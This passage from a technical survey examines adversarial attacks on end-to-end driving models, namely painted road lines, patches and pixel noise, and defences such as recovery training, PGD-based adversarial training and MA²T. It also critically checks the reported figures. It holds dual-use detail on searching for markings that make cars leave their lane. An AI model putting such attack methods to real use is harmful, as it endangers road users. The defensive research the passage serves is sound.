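The imitation learner's training included one kind of augmentation that helped against paint, although it was meant to teach the model to recover from mistakes. A model trained only on drives in which the expert stays in the lane has no examples of how to recover. Codevilla and colleagues first mounted two extra cameras, turned 30 degrees to the left and right, and adjusted the steering labels to match, but the resulting models were still not robust enough. So during some of the recording they also added noise to the expert's steering, which made the car drift, and let the expert bring it back. The training data contain only the expert's correction, so the model learns to return to the lane without learning to leave it.

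*CARLA* (2017), which introduced the simulator, gives the details for the imitation learner. At random moments, the program added a steering disturbance to the left or right, chosen at random, with a fixed strength of 0.15. Each disturbance rose to a peak and fell again over 0.5 to 2 seconds. Boloor and colleagues credit the model's recovery on straight roads to a different technique, random changes in the car's starting position. Both techniques give the model practice in returning to the lane.

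Training on marked roads shows the model misleading paint together with the correct steering. Recovery training shows it only roads without adversarial markings, seen from unusual positions, so a model trained only this way may still swerve at the paint and correct itself after it has left its lane. At 36 km/h, a car pointing 5 degrees away from its lane drifts sideways by almost 0.9 metres per second. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it crosses the line after about one second.

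The painted-line attack results are consistent with this. Under the strongest search, the car usually entered the opposite lane on straight roads but rarely collided, as one would expect if it often recovered late. On right turns, where a swerve to the left quickly takes the car off course, it nearly always collided.

The disturbances in training were also fairly mild. In the frame that Boloor and colleagues analysed, two painted lines shifted the steering output by 0.76. If that figure is on the same scale as the 0.15 used in training, the paint's effect was about five times as large. Paint can also interfere with recovery, because the model relies on camera images to return to the lane, and the painted lines can keep misleading it while they remain in view.

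An attacker can also plan for the recovery. Yang and colleagues designed some patterns using only frames from the car's normal path. For others, they added frames from two more drives, one with random deviations to the left and one with random deviations to the right, which approximated what the camera would see once the car had begun to swerve. Adding these frames raised the average penalty for five-rectangle patterns from 4.17 to 6.65 points.

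Recovery training and marked roads can still complement each other. If the program composites lines only into frames from well-centred drives, the training data never shows those lines from the position the car reaches after a small error. Adding them to the recovery drives too, with the expert's correction as the label, would teach the model to return to its lane while the lines are still in view.

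### Evidence from models with other kinds of augmentation

The most direct test of this defence would be to retrain an end-to-end driving model on randomly marked roads and then search again for lines that make it fail. It is unclear whether anyone has published such a test. Boloor and colleagues tested no defence, and Yang and colleagues used compositing only to design attacks. In September 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that no earlier study had applied adversarial training to end-to-end driving models. The evidence on augmentation therefore comes from models trained on images altered in other ways.

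According to *CARLA*, the imitation learner's training images had random blur, noise and colour changes, much like those of Codevilla and colleagues. Painted lines still made the model leave the road. We can't tell whether the alterations reduced the damage without comparing it with a copy trained on unaltered images.

More recent planners use rotation. *DriveSuprim* (2025) describes a planner trained on rotated views to compensate for data in which cars mostly drive straight. The paper claims to be the first study of corruption-based augmentation for end-to-end driving models, but this claim is too broad because the imitation learner was trained with blur and noise eight years earlier.

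Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, used the same idea in GTRS-Aug, a planner that scores thousands of candidate paths and picks the best. They rotated the camera view horizontally during training and changed the labels to match. They also gave the planner extra training in telling apart the most promising paths. On a benchmark of difficult scenes, including some synthetic images with blur and distortion, GTRS-Aug scored 43.4, and a comparable planner without these changes scored 40.6. The gain cannot be credited to rotation alone, and neither change involved lines or patches on the road.

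*Off the Rails* later tested attacks on four planners, including GTRS-Aug. On one driving log, physical patches lowered GTRS-Aug's driving score by 10.2%, the smallest drop of the four, and the study suggests that augmentation made it more resistant to these patches. The score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. The table gives the percentage by which each planner's score fell under three attacks. In the last column, the attacker could change each pixel value in the front camera's image by at most 8 steps out of 255.

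| Planner | Patch, one driving log | Patch, half of the test logs | Pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 18.5 | 13.4 | 60.0 |
| GTRS-DP | 15.2 | 2.9 | 80.1 |
| GTRS-Aug | 10.2 | 7.4 | 72.9 |
| GTRS-Dense | 26.2 | 3.3 | 39.8 |

A program inserted the patch into the camera image on the nearest vehicle 5 to 10 metres away, where it covered half the vehicle's height and half its width. Because the patch was not on the road, the result provides little evidence about road markings, even if augmentation did help.

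The evidence that it helped is also weak. All the collision rates for the single log are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests a test of only about 12 scenes. If so, the patch raised collisions from two to three for GTRS-Aug and from two to four for DiffusionDrive, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. An unoptimised patch with a random texture also raised DiffusionDrive's count from two to three.

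The ranking changes when results are measured across half of the test logs. GTRS-Aug had the second-largest loss, and its collision rate rose from 2.6% to 9.1%. GTRS-Dense, which had lost the most on the single log, lost only 3.3%. The planners also differ in how many candidate paths they consider and how they score them, so even a stable ranking would not isolate the effect of augmentation. Isolating it would require comparing two copies of the same planner, one trained with the altered images and one without.

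The pixel attack raised GTRS-Aug's collision rate from 9.5% to 45.0%, and the share of cases in which it left the road from 0.4% to 47.9%. In a test on a smaller set of scenes, a budget of only 2 steps produced a collision rate of 30.4%. Randomly changing the attacked images before they reached the planner helped GTRS-Aug little. On the logs used for that comparison, colour changes, smoothing and noise reduced its loss from 65.1% to between 60.3% and 62.8%. DiffusionDrive benefited more, with smoothing cutting its loss from 57.8% to 33.0%.

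## Adversarial training against small pixel changes

Training on rotated views left GTRS-Aug vulnerable to pixel changes that a driver would hardly notice. Adversarial training targets such changes directly. Its inner search for the most damaging pixel change usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD).

### How projected gradient descent works

PGD builds on a simpler attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes the gradient of the loss only once. FGSM shifts every pixel by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss changed in a straight line over such small distances, it would rise by

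$$\varepsilon \sum_n \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_n}\right|$$

Each term is tiny, but there are many of them. CARLA's imitation learner receives a small image of 200 by 88 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 52,800 terms.

The loss of a neural network does not follow a straight line for long, so the best direction changes along the way. PGD therefore takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

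$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and sgn keeps only the sign of each gradient value. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ replaces the result with the nearest image within the budget. For example, with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), a pixel with a brightness of 0.400 on a scale from 0 to 1 may move between 0.369 and 0.431. If the step size is 2/255 and the gradient stays positive, the pixel reaches 0.431 after four steps, and the projection keeps it there. If the sign then changes, the pixel moves back down.

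PGD's extra steps can make an attack much stronger. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared FGSM and PGD on models that predict a car's path from 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and nearby traffic. FGSM increased the error at the end of the path by 1.8 to 2.9 metres. Ten steps of PGD often increased it by more than 5 metres, and in one case by nearly 8.

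PGD can still stop at an alteration that is not the worst one available. Mądry and colleagues examined this risk by starting the search from 100,000 random points around the same image. The searches ended at different alterations with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much worse alterations, so a model trained against PGD would resist all such attacks. They tested classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. Under the strongest attack, the best digit classifier still got more than 89% of images right, while the best photograph classifier got 46% right. The worst alteration may be harder to find for a planner with six cameras and several interacting modules.

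### Early tests on steering models

Before planners such as UniAD existed, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020) tried a simpler form of adversarial training in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*. They used three networks that predict a steering angle from one camera image: Epoch, Nvidia's DAVE-2 and an adapted version of the image classifier VGG16. They trained the networks on 33,805 frames of real driving. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the steering output by more than 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1.

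The researchers tested five attacks. IT-FGSM takes five gradient-sign steps. Opt uses an optimiser to look for a small change that shifts the steering by a set amount, and AdvGAN trains a second network to generate the noise. Opt and AdvGAN also have universal versions, which apply one noise pattern to every image. For each attack, the researchers added images altered by that attack to the training data and retrained the model. The table gives each attack's percentage success rate before and after this retraining.

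| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT-FGSM | 59.2 → 39.3 | 31.8 → 12.0 | 16.2 → 5.8 |
| Opt | 91.2 → 90.3 | 99.3 → 90.3 | 95.8 → 100 |
| Opt, universal | 99.9 → 100 | 99.9 → 100 | 99.9 → 100 |
| AdvGAN | 99.5 → 99.8 | 99.5 → 99.8 | 98.0 → 99.8 |
| AdvGAN, universal | 99.8 → 99.3 | 96.4 → 89.5 | 96.3 → 91.8 |

Retraining clearly helped only against IT-FGSM, which was already the weakest attack. One likely reason is that the researchers made the altered images in advance. The network learned to handle those images, but an attacker with access to the retrained network could make new ones. Repeating the inner search after every update is meant to prevent this.

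The attacks also differed in the size of the changes they could make. AdvGAN could change a pixel value by up to 0.3, while the setting that controls the size of IT-FGSM's changes was 0.01. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on very small changes to withstand ones many times larger.

*Preventing Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Models* (Sajid, Anam and colleagues, 2023), a later study of five attacks on three driving models, reports 95% accuracy for its defences. This figure appears to be a classifier's accuracy, so it does not measure how well a defended car would steer.

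### How MA²T trains a planner

A planner such as UniAD is harder to train adversarially than a steering network. Each module has its own loss, and a change that badly disrupts the map may barely affect the planned path. Changes to the image also reach the planning module only through earlier modules. Zhang and colleagues addressed both problems with module-wise adaptive adversarial training (MA²T), which adds noise inside the planner as well as to the camera images.

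In UniAD, MA²T adds noise at five points. The first is the camera image. The other four are connections between modules, where the noise alters learned features instead of pixels: from tracking to motion forecasting, from mapping to motion forecasting, from motion forecasting to occupancy forecasting, and from motion forecasting to planning. With $\delta_k$ for the noise at point $k$ and $\varepsilon_k$ for its budget, the inner search is

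$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_5} \; \sum_{j=1}^{5} L_j\big(f_\theta(x;\,\delta_1,\dots,\delta_5),\,y\big) \qquad \text{with } \|\delta_k\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_k$$

where $L_j$ is the loss of module $j$. The search uses five steps of PGD, with a budget of 0.8 for the image and 0.1 for each connection.

Zhang and colleagues optimise all five noises to maximise the same total loss. They also tried optimising each noise to maximise the loss of the nearest module, and optimising all five to maximise the planning loss alone, but using the total loss reduced planning error the most. Noise at all five points worked better than noise at fewer, and noise on the connection from tracking to motion forecasting contributed most.

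The second part of MA²T adjusts how much each module's loss counts. Every 100 batches of training data, it compares the module's two latest recorded losses and computes a new weight $W_j$:

$$R_j = \frac{L_j^{t-1}}{L_j^{t-2}}, \qquad \gamma_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{R_j - \bar R}{\sigma_R}\right), \qquad \beta_j = \frac{M\gamma_j}{\sum_k \gamma_k}$$

$$W_j^{t+1} = r\,W_j^{t} + (1-r)\,\beta_j$$

A ratio $R_j$ below 1 means that the module's loss has fallen. The mean and standard deviation of the ratios over all $M$ modules are $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$. The parameter $r$, set to 0.2, determines how much of the old weight remains. A module gets more weight the more slowly it improves.

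Suppose all five weights start at 1 and the ratios are 0.96, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. The new weights are then 0.32, 0.45, 0.71, 1.23 and 2.29. The module whose loss did not change gets about seven times the weight of the one whose loss fell by 4%, because dividing by $\sigma_R$ magnifies small differences. Yet Zhang and colleagues report weights close to 1 (1.023 for planning, 1.009 for tracking and 0.981 for mapping). Unless these are averages over many updates, the program probably used a different formula. The paper's step-by-step algorithm also inverts the ratio, which would favour the modules that improve fastest. Anyone reproducing the method will need the original code.

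Because adversarial training is slow, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned already trained models. For UniAD, one pass through the data took a day on eight processors with 80 GB of memory each. Under PGD attacks, the planning error fell from 2.43 metres before fine-tuning to 1.72 after three passes, and only to 1.68 after five.

### Planning errors under attack

The main tests used nuScenes, a data set of recorded drives. The table gives the planning error, which is the average distance in metres between the planned positions and those of the human driver over the next three seconds. "Standard" covers four ordinary kinds of adversarial training that alter only the image. MI-FGSM is a multi-step attack with momentum, and AutoAttack is a widely used collection of attacks.

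| Attack | UniAD, no defence | UniAD, standard | UniAD, MA²T | VAD, no defence | VAD, standard | VAD, MA²T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.38–1.46 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.14–1.28 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.30–1.47 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.30–1.37 | 0.94 |
| MI-FGSM | 2.47 | 2.06–2.44 | 1.70 | 1.12 | 1.20–1.34 | 1.09 |
| PGD, ℓ1 budget | 1.56 | 1.60–1.70 | 1.55 | 1.11 | 1.17–1.32 | 1.09 |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget | 1.62 | 1.63–1.75 | 1.52 | 1.24 | 1.18–1.32 | 1.18 |
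| PGD, ℓ∞ budget | 2.43 | 1.99–2.28 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.20–1.33 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.15–2.68 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.42–1.48 | 1.24 |

MA²T reduced UniAD's error under AutoAttack from 2.55 to 1.78 metres but raised its clean error from 1.08 to 1.28 metres. AutoAttack therefore added 1.47 metres to the undefended planner's error and 0.50 metres to the defended planner's. Standard adversarial training did better than MA²T against FGSM but worse against every other attack, and it reduced clean performance more.

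The evidence that adversarial training helps VAD is much weaker. Standard adversarial training left VAD with a larger error than no defence in 23 of the 24 combinations of attack and training method. MA²T reduced the error under every attack, but only by 0.02 to 0.11 metres, and it raised the error on clean inputs by 0.35 metres. The paper's text reports a reduction of 0.58 metres for VAD, but no figure in this table supports that.

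VAD may have seemed hard to attack because it relies heavily on its measured speed. According to *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025), setting VAD's speed input to zero raised its planning error by more than 800%. About 75% of nuScenes is simple straight driving, where a planner can come close to the human driver's path by continuing at the current speed. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) likewise warns that planners score better on this type of error when they use measured speed and acceleration. An attack on the images doesn't change the speed reading, so a small increase in error doesn't prove that VAD sees the road correctly.

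Zhang and colleagues also transferred attacks from other models, without using the target's gradients. With noise designed on the original UniAD, the error was 1.93 metres for the undefended planner and 1.61 metres for the defended one. With noise from VAD, the errors were 2.12 and 1.61 metres. For VAD itself, the defence changed the error by at most 0.06 metres, and slightly increased it against noise from conventionally trained models. MA²T also lowered the error by 0.15 metres on average when the images contained natural disturbances such as snow, frost or low contrast.

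### Reasons to doubt the measured robustness

The defended VAD has a planning error of 1.08 metres on clean images, 0.89 metres under PGD with an ℓ∞ budget, and 0.72 metres under noise transferred from UniAD. The attacks therefore seem to have improved its planning. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so a thorough search for the largest planning error could never end below the clean value. The searches may have raised the losses of other modules and improved the path by chance. Adversarial training can also make a model's gradients misleading, so that the search misses damaging changes that still exist. Or the clean figure may be wrong, since 0.72 is almost exactly the clean error of the undefended VAD.

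UniAD's results are similarly puzzling. In a separate test of the adaptive weights, Zhang and colleagues report an error under PGD of 1.23 metres with the weights and 1.31 metres without them. Their main results give 1.72 metres for the full method, under what appears to be the same attack.

The attacks used only five steps. In some of the tests, and possibly all, each step was a fifth of the budget, so a pixel that started at its recorded value could reach the limit only if the gradient kept the same sign at every step. Zhang and colleagues repeated each attack from five random starting points, which helps, but more steps can make an attack much stronger. With a budget of 8/255, *Off the Rails* reports a collision rate for GTRS-Aug of 31.7% after five steps, 44.3% after ten and 60.8% after fifty. A fifty-step attack would quite possibly also do far more damage to a planner trained with MA²T.

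The attack's objective can matter as much as the number of steps. In *Off the Rails*, an attack that maximised GTRS-Dense's training loss gave a collision rate of 8.0%, compared with 7.9% without an attack. With the same budget, an attack aimed at unsafe paths raised the rate to 25.8%.

Zhang and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, which add noise at every module of the defended planner. The most damaging attack maximised only the planning loss. MA²T reduced UniAD's error under this attack by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies a fall from about 6.0 to 2.5 metres. The defended planner still performed much worse than it did under AutoAttack. However, the attacker in this test could alter signals inside the planner, which someone who controls only the image or the road cannot do directly.

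The printed budgets raise further questions. Zhang and colleagues limited each change to 0.2 under the ℓ∞ norm and derived the other two budgets from the image size, giving 240 for ℓ1 and 288,000 for ℓ2. A nuScenes image has 1,600 × 900 = 1,440,000 pixels. If every pixel changes by 0.2, the norms are

$$\ell_1:\; 1{,}440{,}000 \times 0.2 = 288{,}000 \qquad\quad \ell_2:\; 0.2 \times \sqrt{1{,}440{,}000} = 240$$

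so the paper seems to have swapped them. With the corrected figures, and counting one value per pixel, every change within the ℓ∞ budget also fits within the other two. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks should then have done at least as much damage as the ℓ∞ attack. On undefended UniAD they did far less, with errors of 1.56 and 1.62 metres instead of 2.43. If the experiments really used the swapped figures, the ℓ2 result would be even stranger, because a limit of 288,000 would hardly restrict the attacker. In either case, the ℓ2 search at least seems to have stopped well short of the worst alteration.

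It is also unclear how visible the noise was, because we don't know what scale it was measured on. If brightness ran from 0 to 1, a change of 0.2 would be 51 of 255 steps, which is easy to see. But Zhang and colleagues also trained with image noise of up to 3.2, which is impossible on that scale, so they probably measured it on rescaled images. We therefore can't compare their noise limit directly with the 8/255 in *Off the Rails*.

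### Closed-loop tests with universal noise

Zhang and colleagues also had both planners drive in CARLA. They computed one universal noise pattern from images collected in the simulator and added it to the camera images during the drive. The pattern stayed fixed to the image, not to a place on the road, so the experiment did not test a road marking. The table gives the overall driving score and the success rate in emergency braking; higher is better for both.

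| Planner | Condition | Driving score | Emergency braking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Undefended, clean | 39.42 | 14.54 |
| UniAD | Undefended, attacked | 37.91 | 7.27 |
| UniAD | MA²T, attacked | 38.86 | 27.41 |
| VAD | Undefended, clean | 37.72 | 14.54 |
| VAD | Undefended, attacked | 25.64 | 0.00 |
| VAD | MA²T, attacked | 35.39 | 11.80 |

The defended VAD's driving score is 35.39 in the paper's table but 26.87 in its text. The attack lowered the undefended planner's score by 12.08 points, and MA²T recovered 81% of this loss according to the table but only 10% according to the text. The strength of the main evidence that the defence works in closed loop therefore depends on which figure is correct.

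UniAD lost only 1.51 points to begin with, and the paper doesn't report variation between runs, so the recovery of 0.95 points could be chance. The paper reports an emergency braking score of 27.41 for the defended UniAD under attack, almost twice the undefended planner's score on clean images, but it gives the same figure for the defended UniAD's success rate on traffic signs, which suggests a copying error. It gives no closed-loop scores for the defended planners on clean images.

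VAD looked more robust than UniAD in the open-loop tests, but it lost about eight times as many points when its outputs drove the car. This supports the suspicion that VAD's reliance on measured speed had hidden some of the damage in the earlier tests.

A stronger universal pattern might also have done more harm. *UniAda*, an attack that uses one noise pattern for all images, produced steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than those of its closest competitor, depending on the driving model. In *Off the Rails*, a single pattern designed with full knowledge of DiffusionDrive caused collisions in 34.7% of cases, not far below the 44.3% caused by new noise for every frame.

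### Work since MA²T

It is unclear whether anyone has extended MA²T to newer planners or attacked it again with more steps. In *NutVLM*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) avoid adversarial training, which they consider impractical for large vision-language models because it requires too much computing and reduces performance on clean images. Their defence instead checks images while the model is running. It greys out suspected patches, and if it detects noise across the whole image, it can add corrective text to the model's prompt. The average improvement was 3.83% against patches and 1.06% against whole-image noise.

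Adversarial training can also alter the traffic around the car instead of the pixels. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes fine-tuning a planner on dangerous traffic scenes designed for it. In closed-loop tests, this cut the collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% for the planner SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. Adversarial scenes not aimed at any planner reduced SparseDrive's rate to 19.1% but not DiffusionDrive's, which was 38.8%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because those scenes also had less suitable driving labels. Still, it supports the idea behind the inner search, that training examples should target the model's own weaknesses. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) also fine-tunes planners against hostile traffic, but neither method trains them to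 ignore adversarial road markings.

### Why a pixel budget does not describe paint

If asphalt has a brightness of 0.40 and black paint lowers it to 0.05, the change of 0.35 is about eleven times a budget of 8/255, so the painted image lies far outside the threat set. But the line covers only a small part of the image, so a norm that adds up the changes over all pixels can still be small. The table compares whole-image noise with the same line at three distances, for an image of 200 by 88 pixels with one brightness value per pixel.

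| Change to the image | Largest change to a pixel (ℓ∞) | ℓ2 norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel by 8/255 | 0.031 | 4.2 | 552 |
| Line covering 0.1% (18 pixels) | 0.35 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Line covering 1% (176 pixels) | 0.35 | 4.6 | 62 |
| Line covering 5% (880 pixels) | 0.35 | 10.4 | 308 |

The line's size is always eleven times the noise's budget in the ℓ∞ norm, but always smaller than the noise in the ℓ1 norm. In the ℓ2 norm, the line starts within the noise's budget and exceeds it as the car approaches, even though the paint does not change.

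Raising the ℓ∞ budget to 0.35 would bring the line into the threat set, but it would also let an attacker erase every lane line in view and draw false ones elsewhere. Erasing a white lane line with a brightness of 0.80 on asphalt at 0.40 takes changes of only 0.20, which bring both to 0.60. The training label would still be the original steering, although the image might no longer contain the information needed to work it out. A model trained on such images would probably learn to rely less on the camera or drive very cautiously.

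A large ℓ2 budget has a similar problem. It would allow the painted line, but also an equally dark shape over the car in front or a traffic light, where someone painting the road could not put one.

The noise that MA²T adds between modules might get around this mismatch, because it covers any change to the features smaller than the budget, whatever the cause. If a painted line shifted the features passing from the mapping module to motion forecasting by less than 0.1, the later modules would have trained on changes of that size. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure how far paint shifts these features. A line that the mapping module mistook for a lane divider could shift them by much more than that, and consistently from frame to frame.

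A mask describes a local attack more closely, and Peng and colleagues use one for patches. The attacker can choose any brightness inside the mask but cannot change the image outside it. This captures a strong change to a small area, but it still allows shapes and colours that no road paint could produce. An inner search for road markings would have to adjust the position, angle, length and colour of the paint instead of individual pixels.

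## Adversarial training with simulated road markings

For painted markings, the inner search looks for the position, angle, length, width and colour of the lines that make the current model drive worst. The program then trains the model to drive correctly over those lines and searches again.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this defence on an end-to-end driving model, although most of its components exist. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik worked on the painted-line attack, on a method that uses gradients to find damaging patterns, and on a study that trained image classifiers on adversarial stickers.

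### The training loop

Suppose that a developer has a trained model, a set of road stretches in a simulator and an automated driver that follows the map. One round of training could go as follows:

1. For each stretch of road, search the threat set $S$ for the patterns that take the current model furthest from its normal driving.
2. Let the model drive over the worst patterns and record every camera frame.
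3. For each frame, store the action that the automated driver would take from the car's position at that moment.
4. Train the model on these frames, on marked frames from earlier rounds, and on an equal number of frames from unmarked roads.
5. Start the next round with the updated model. Stop when new searches on roads kept out of the training no longer find patterns that cause infractions.

The model must drive while the program records, so that the frames show the positions the car reaches after the markings have misled it. Also training on frames from earlier rounds makes the model less likely to become vulnerable again to patterns it had learned to handle.

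Labels are a bigger problem here than in data augmentation. Random sampling rarely produces a marking that looks like a real lane line, but a search for the most damaging pattern may well find one, because the model is supposed to follow lane lines. If $S$ allows long white or yellow lines, training could teach the model to ignore real lane markings. The developer therefore has to restrict colours and shapes before the search starts, which means the model isn't trained to resist a convincing false lane line.

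### From one image to a whole drive

In image classification, the inner search can choose a new alteration for every image. A painted pattern stays the same for the whole drive. With $M$ stretches of road and $T_m$ frames on stretch $m$, the training objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \; \max_{\delta \in S} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T_m} L\big(f_\theta(x_{m,t}),\, y_{m,t}\big)$$

where $x_{m,t}$ is the camera image in frame $t$ and $y_{m,t}$ the correct action from the car's position in that frame. The maximum stands outside the sum over frames, so a single pattern $\delta$ has to do its damage in all of them. A program that picked the worst pattern separately for each frame would prepare the model for an attacker who repaints the road ten times a second.

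The image $x_{m,t}$ depends on the pattern because the paint is visible in it and because the paint's effect on earlier steering has changed where the car is. The image also depends on the model's parameters, because a different model would have driven elsewhere. The training step ignores this dependence and treats the recorded frames as fixed. The next round partly corrects the resulting error by driving the roads again with the updated model.

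The loss also doesn't measure how errors accumulate over a drive. Suppose the steering is wrong by 0.1 in each of 20 frames. The squared errors add up to 0.2 whether the errors all push the car left or alternate between left and right. Steady errors can carry the car out of its lane, while alternating ones nearly cancel out. The absolute steering difference, the most effective objective in the painted-line attack, also ignores the direction of errors, so it would make sense to search with path deviation as well. But if the search and the training step use different measures, a low training loss is weak evidence of how the model handles the worst pattern.

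### Image classifiers trained on adversarial stickers

The closest tests of training on visible, local changes are six or seven years old and come from image classification. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) began by testing whether training under a pixel budget also protects against physical attacks. They used stickers on stop signs and adversarial eyeglass frames that cover 6.5% of a face image. Against strong versions of these attacks, the best pixel-budget models recognised fewer than 40% of the faces and fewer than 50% of the stop signs.

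Adversarial training worked against small changes spread across the image. One face-recognition model, trained on changes whose limit rose to 16 brightness steps, was still right in 74% of cases when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 steps. Most of this protection disappeared when the attacker instead made strong changes to a small area.

Wu and colleagues then trained classifiers on adversarial rectangles. The attacker places one rectangle anywhere in the image and can change the pixel values inside it by up to half the brightness range. The inner search first slides a plain grey rectangle across the image, keeps the position with the highest loss, and then uses PGD to adjust the pixels inside. A faster version tries only the positions where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels, using 30 positions for faces and 10 for traffic signs.

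Accuracy on stop signs under the sticker attack was over 90% with the full position search and about 85% with the faster version. The test set contained only 40 stop signs, so the difference is about two signs. The stickers were also added digitally rather than photographed on real signs.

The two-stage search would suit painted lines well. A program could first find the worst position and angle for a plain black line, then adjust the line's length, width and colour.

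*Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) compared several ways of choosing a patch's position. The patches measured 8 by 8 pixels in images of 32 by 32, and were kept out of the centre to avoid hiding the object. After each change to the patch's content, the full search tries moving the patch two pixels up, down, left or right, and keeps the move that raises the loss most. Another search needs less computation because it tries only one random direction.

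The table shows the percentage of images each classifier got wrong under an attack with the full position search. The two data sets are CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

| Training | Photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| No patches | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Random patches in random positions | 99.9 | 79.9 |
| Adversarial patches, fixed position | 85.1 | 93.9 |
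| Adversarial patches, random positions | 63.3 | 16.4 |
| Adversarial patches, cheaper position search | 62.8 | 10.4 |
| Adversarial patches, full position search | 45.1 | 10.6 |

Data augmentation with random patches barely helped. On traffic signs, it left an error of 79.9%, compared with about 10% for adversarial training. This is strong evidence for searching for damaging examples instead of sampling at random, but the gap may be smaller for road paint. A patch of 8 by 8 colour pixels contains 192 numbers, so random values will almost never resemble an optimised patch. A painted line has about six parameters, so random sampling is much more likely to come close to a damaging line.

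For traffic signs, training with adversarial patches that always appeared in the same place protected models less well than training with random patches placed anywhere. A driving model trained with markings at only a few points on the road could have the same problem.

The full position search needs five passes through the network per step, whereas a search at a random position needs one. When Rao and colleagues allowed 50 passes per training image, random positions gave the lowest error on photographs, 35.7%, compared with 56.5% for the full search. That was also lower than the 45.1% in the table, for which training used 125 passes. On traffic signs, the position search that takes less computation gave the lowest error, 10.4%. Using more steps to optimise the patch's content can evidently help more than finding a better position. A line of plain paint has hardly any content to optimise,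 so its position and angle probably matter more.

These error rates come from attacks with up to 1,000 steps and 33 starting points per image. Shorter attacks would have produced much lower rates. On photographs, the classifier trained with random positions got 16.4% wrong after 10 attack steps and 57.2% after 1,000.

### Object detection and depth estimation

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of training to object detectors, models that find objects in a scene, using patches combined with faint noise over the whole image. It places a patch at a random point on an object, divides it into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients. The noise can change each pixel by up to 4 steps out of 255.

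The tests used images of people, with patches optimised against each trained detector. Average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, was 37.3% without a defence and 35.4% after training on square patches alone. Adding the whole-image noise raised it to 72.8%, and choosing the squares by gradient raised it to 77.6%.

The failure of plain patch training conflicts with the results for classifiers, and the experiment doesn't show why. The inner search may have been too weak, since PBCAT improves its patches gradually during training instead of running a full search for every image. A driving model might likewise gain little from training on painted lines alone. Adding faint pixel noise to the marked images would be easy to try.

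PBCAT also shows that a threat set can be too large. When the patch's edge grew from 28% to 57% of the object's diagonal, precision under the patch attack fell from 78.3% to 63.4%. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy too much information about the object. On a road, the equivalent would be patterns wide or numerous enough to cover the real lane markings.

PBCAT places its patches at random because a detector could otherwise use the patch to locate the object. Painted lines can create a similar shortcut. If most marked roads in the training data bend to the right, because right turns are easiest to attack, the model may learn to associate paint with steering right. A black line on a straight road could then cause the steering error that the training should prevent. Adding harmless lines to every type of road in the training data would weaken this association.

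The closest precedent in driving comes from depth estimation, in which a network estimates the distance to each point in a camera image. In *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024) altered pictures of objects such as cars to make the objects seem further away, then projected the pictures into recorded street scenes. They varied the distance from 5 to 10 metres and the viewing angle from −30 to 30 degrees, so each alteration appeared in perspective.

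During training, the attacker could change a tenth of an object's pixels by any amount. Under this attack, the average depth error of one network, Monodepth2, fell from 6.08 metres before training to 0.25 metres after. A copy trained with small changes to every pixel had an error of 0.82 metres. When the attacker could change a third of the pixels, the two errors rose to 0.52 and 4.32 metres. Against a separate patch attack, both copies did about equally well, with errors of 0.39 and 0.40 metres, compared with 2.71 metres for the original network. The choice of threat set therefore mattered less here than for stop signs, at least for small patches.

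The study makes training on projected markings look practical. However, a wrong depth estimate in one frame did not change the next frame as a driving model's error would, which is an important difference.

These results come mainly from digital images, but *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that defences that worked on digital images generally also worked on printed patches, in a test with 30 patches and 540 photographs. One exception, PAD, tended to mistake people for patches. The paper singles out LGS and NAPGuard as successful on prints, but both filter out patches rather than retrain the detector, so the result may not carry over to adversarial training.

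### What the search would cost in a simulator

The inner search is the expensive part. The Bayesian search in the painted-line attack used 1,000 drives for each stretch of road. At 30 seconds per drive, one search takes

$$1{,}000 \times 30\ \text{s} = 30{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 8.3\ \text{hours}$$

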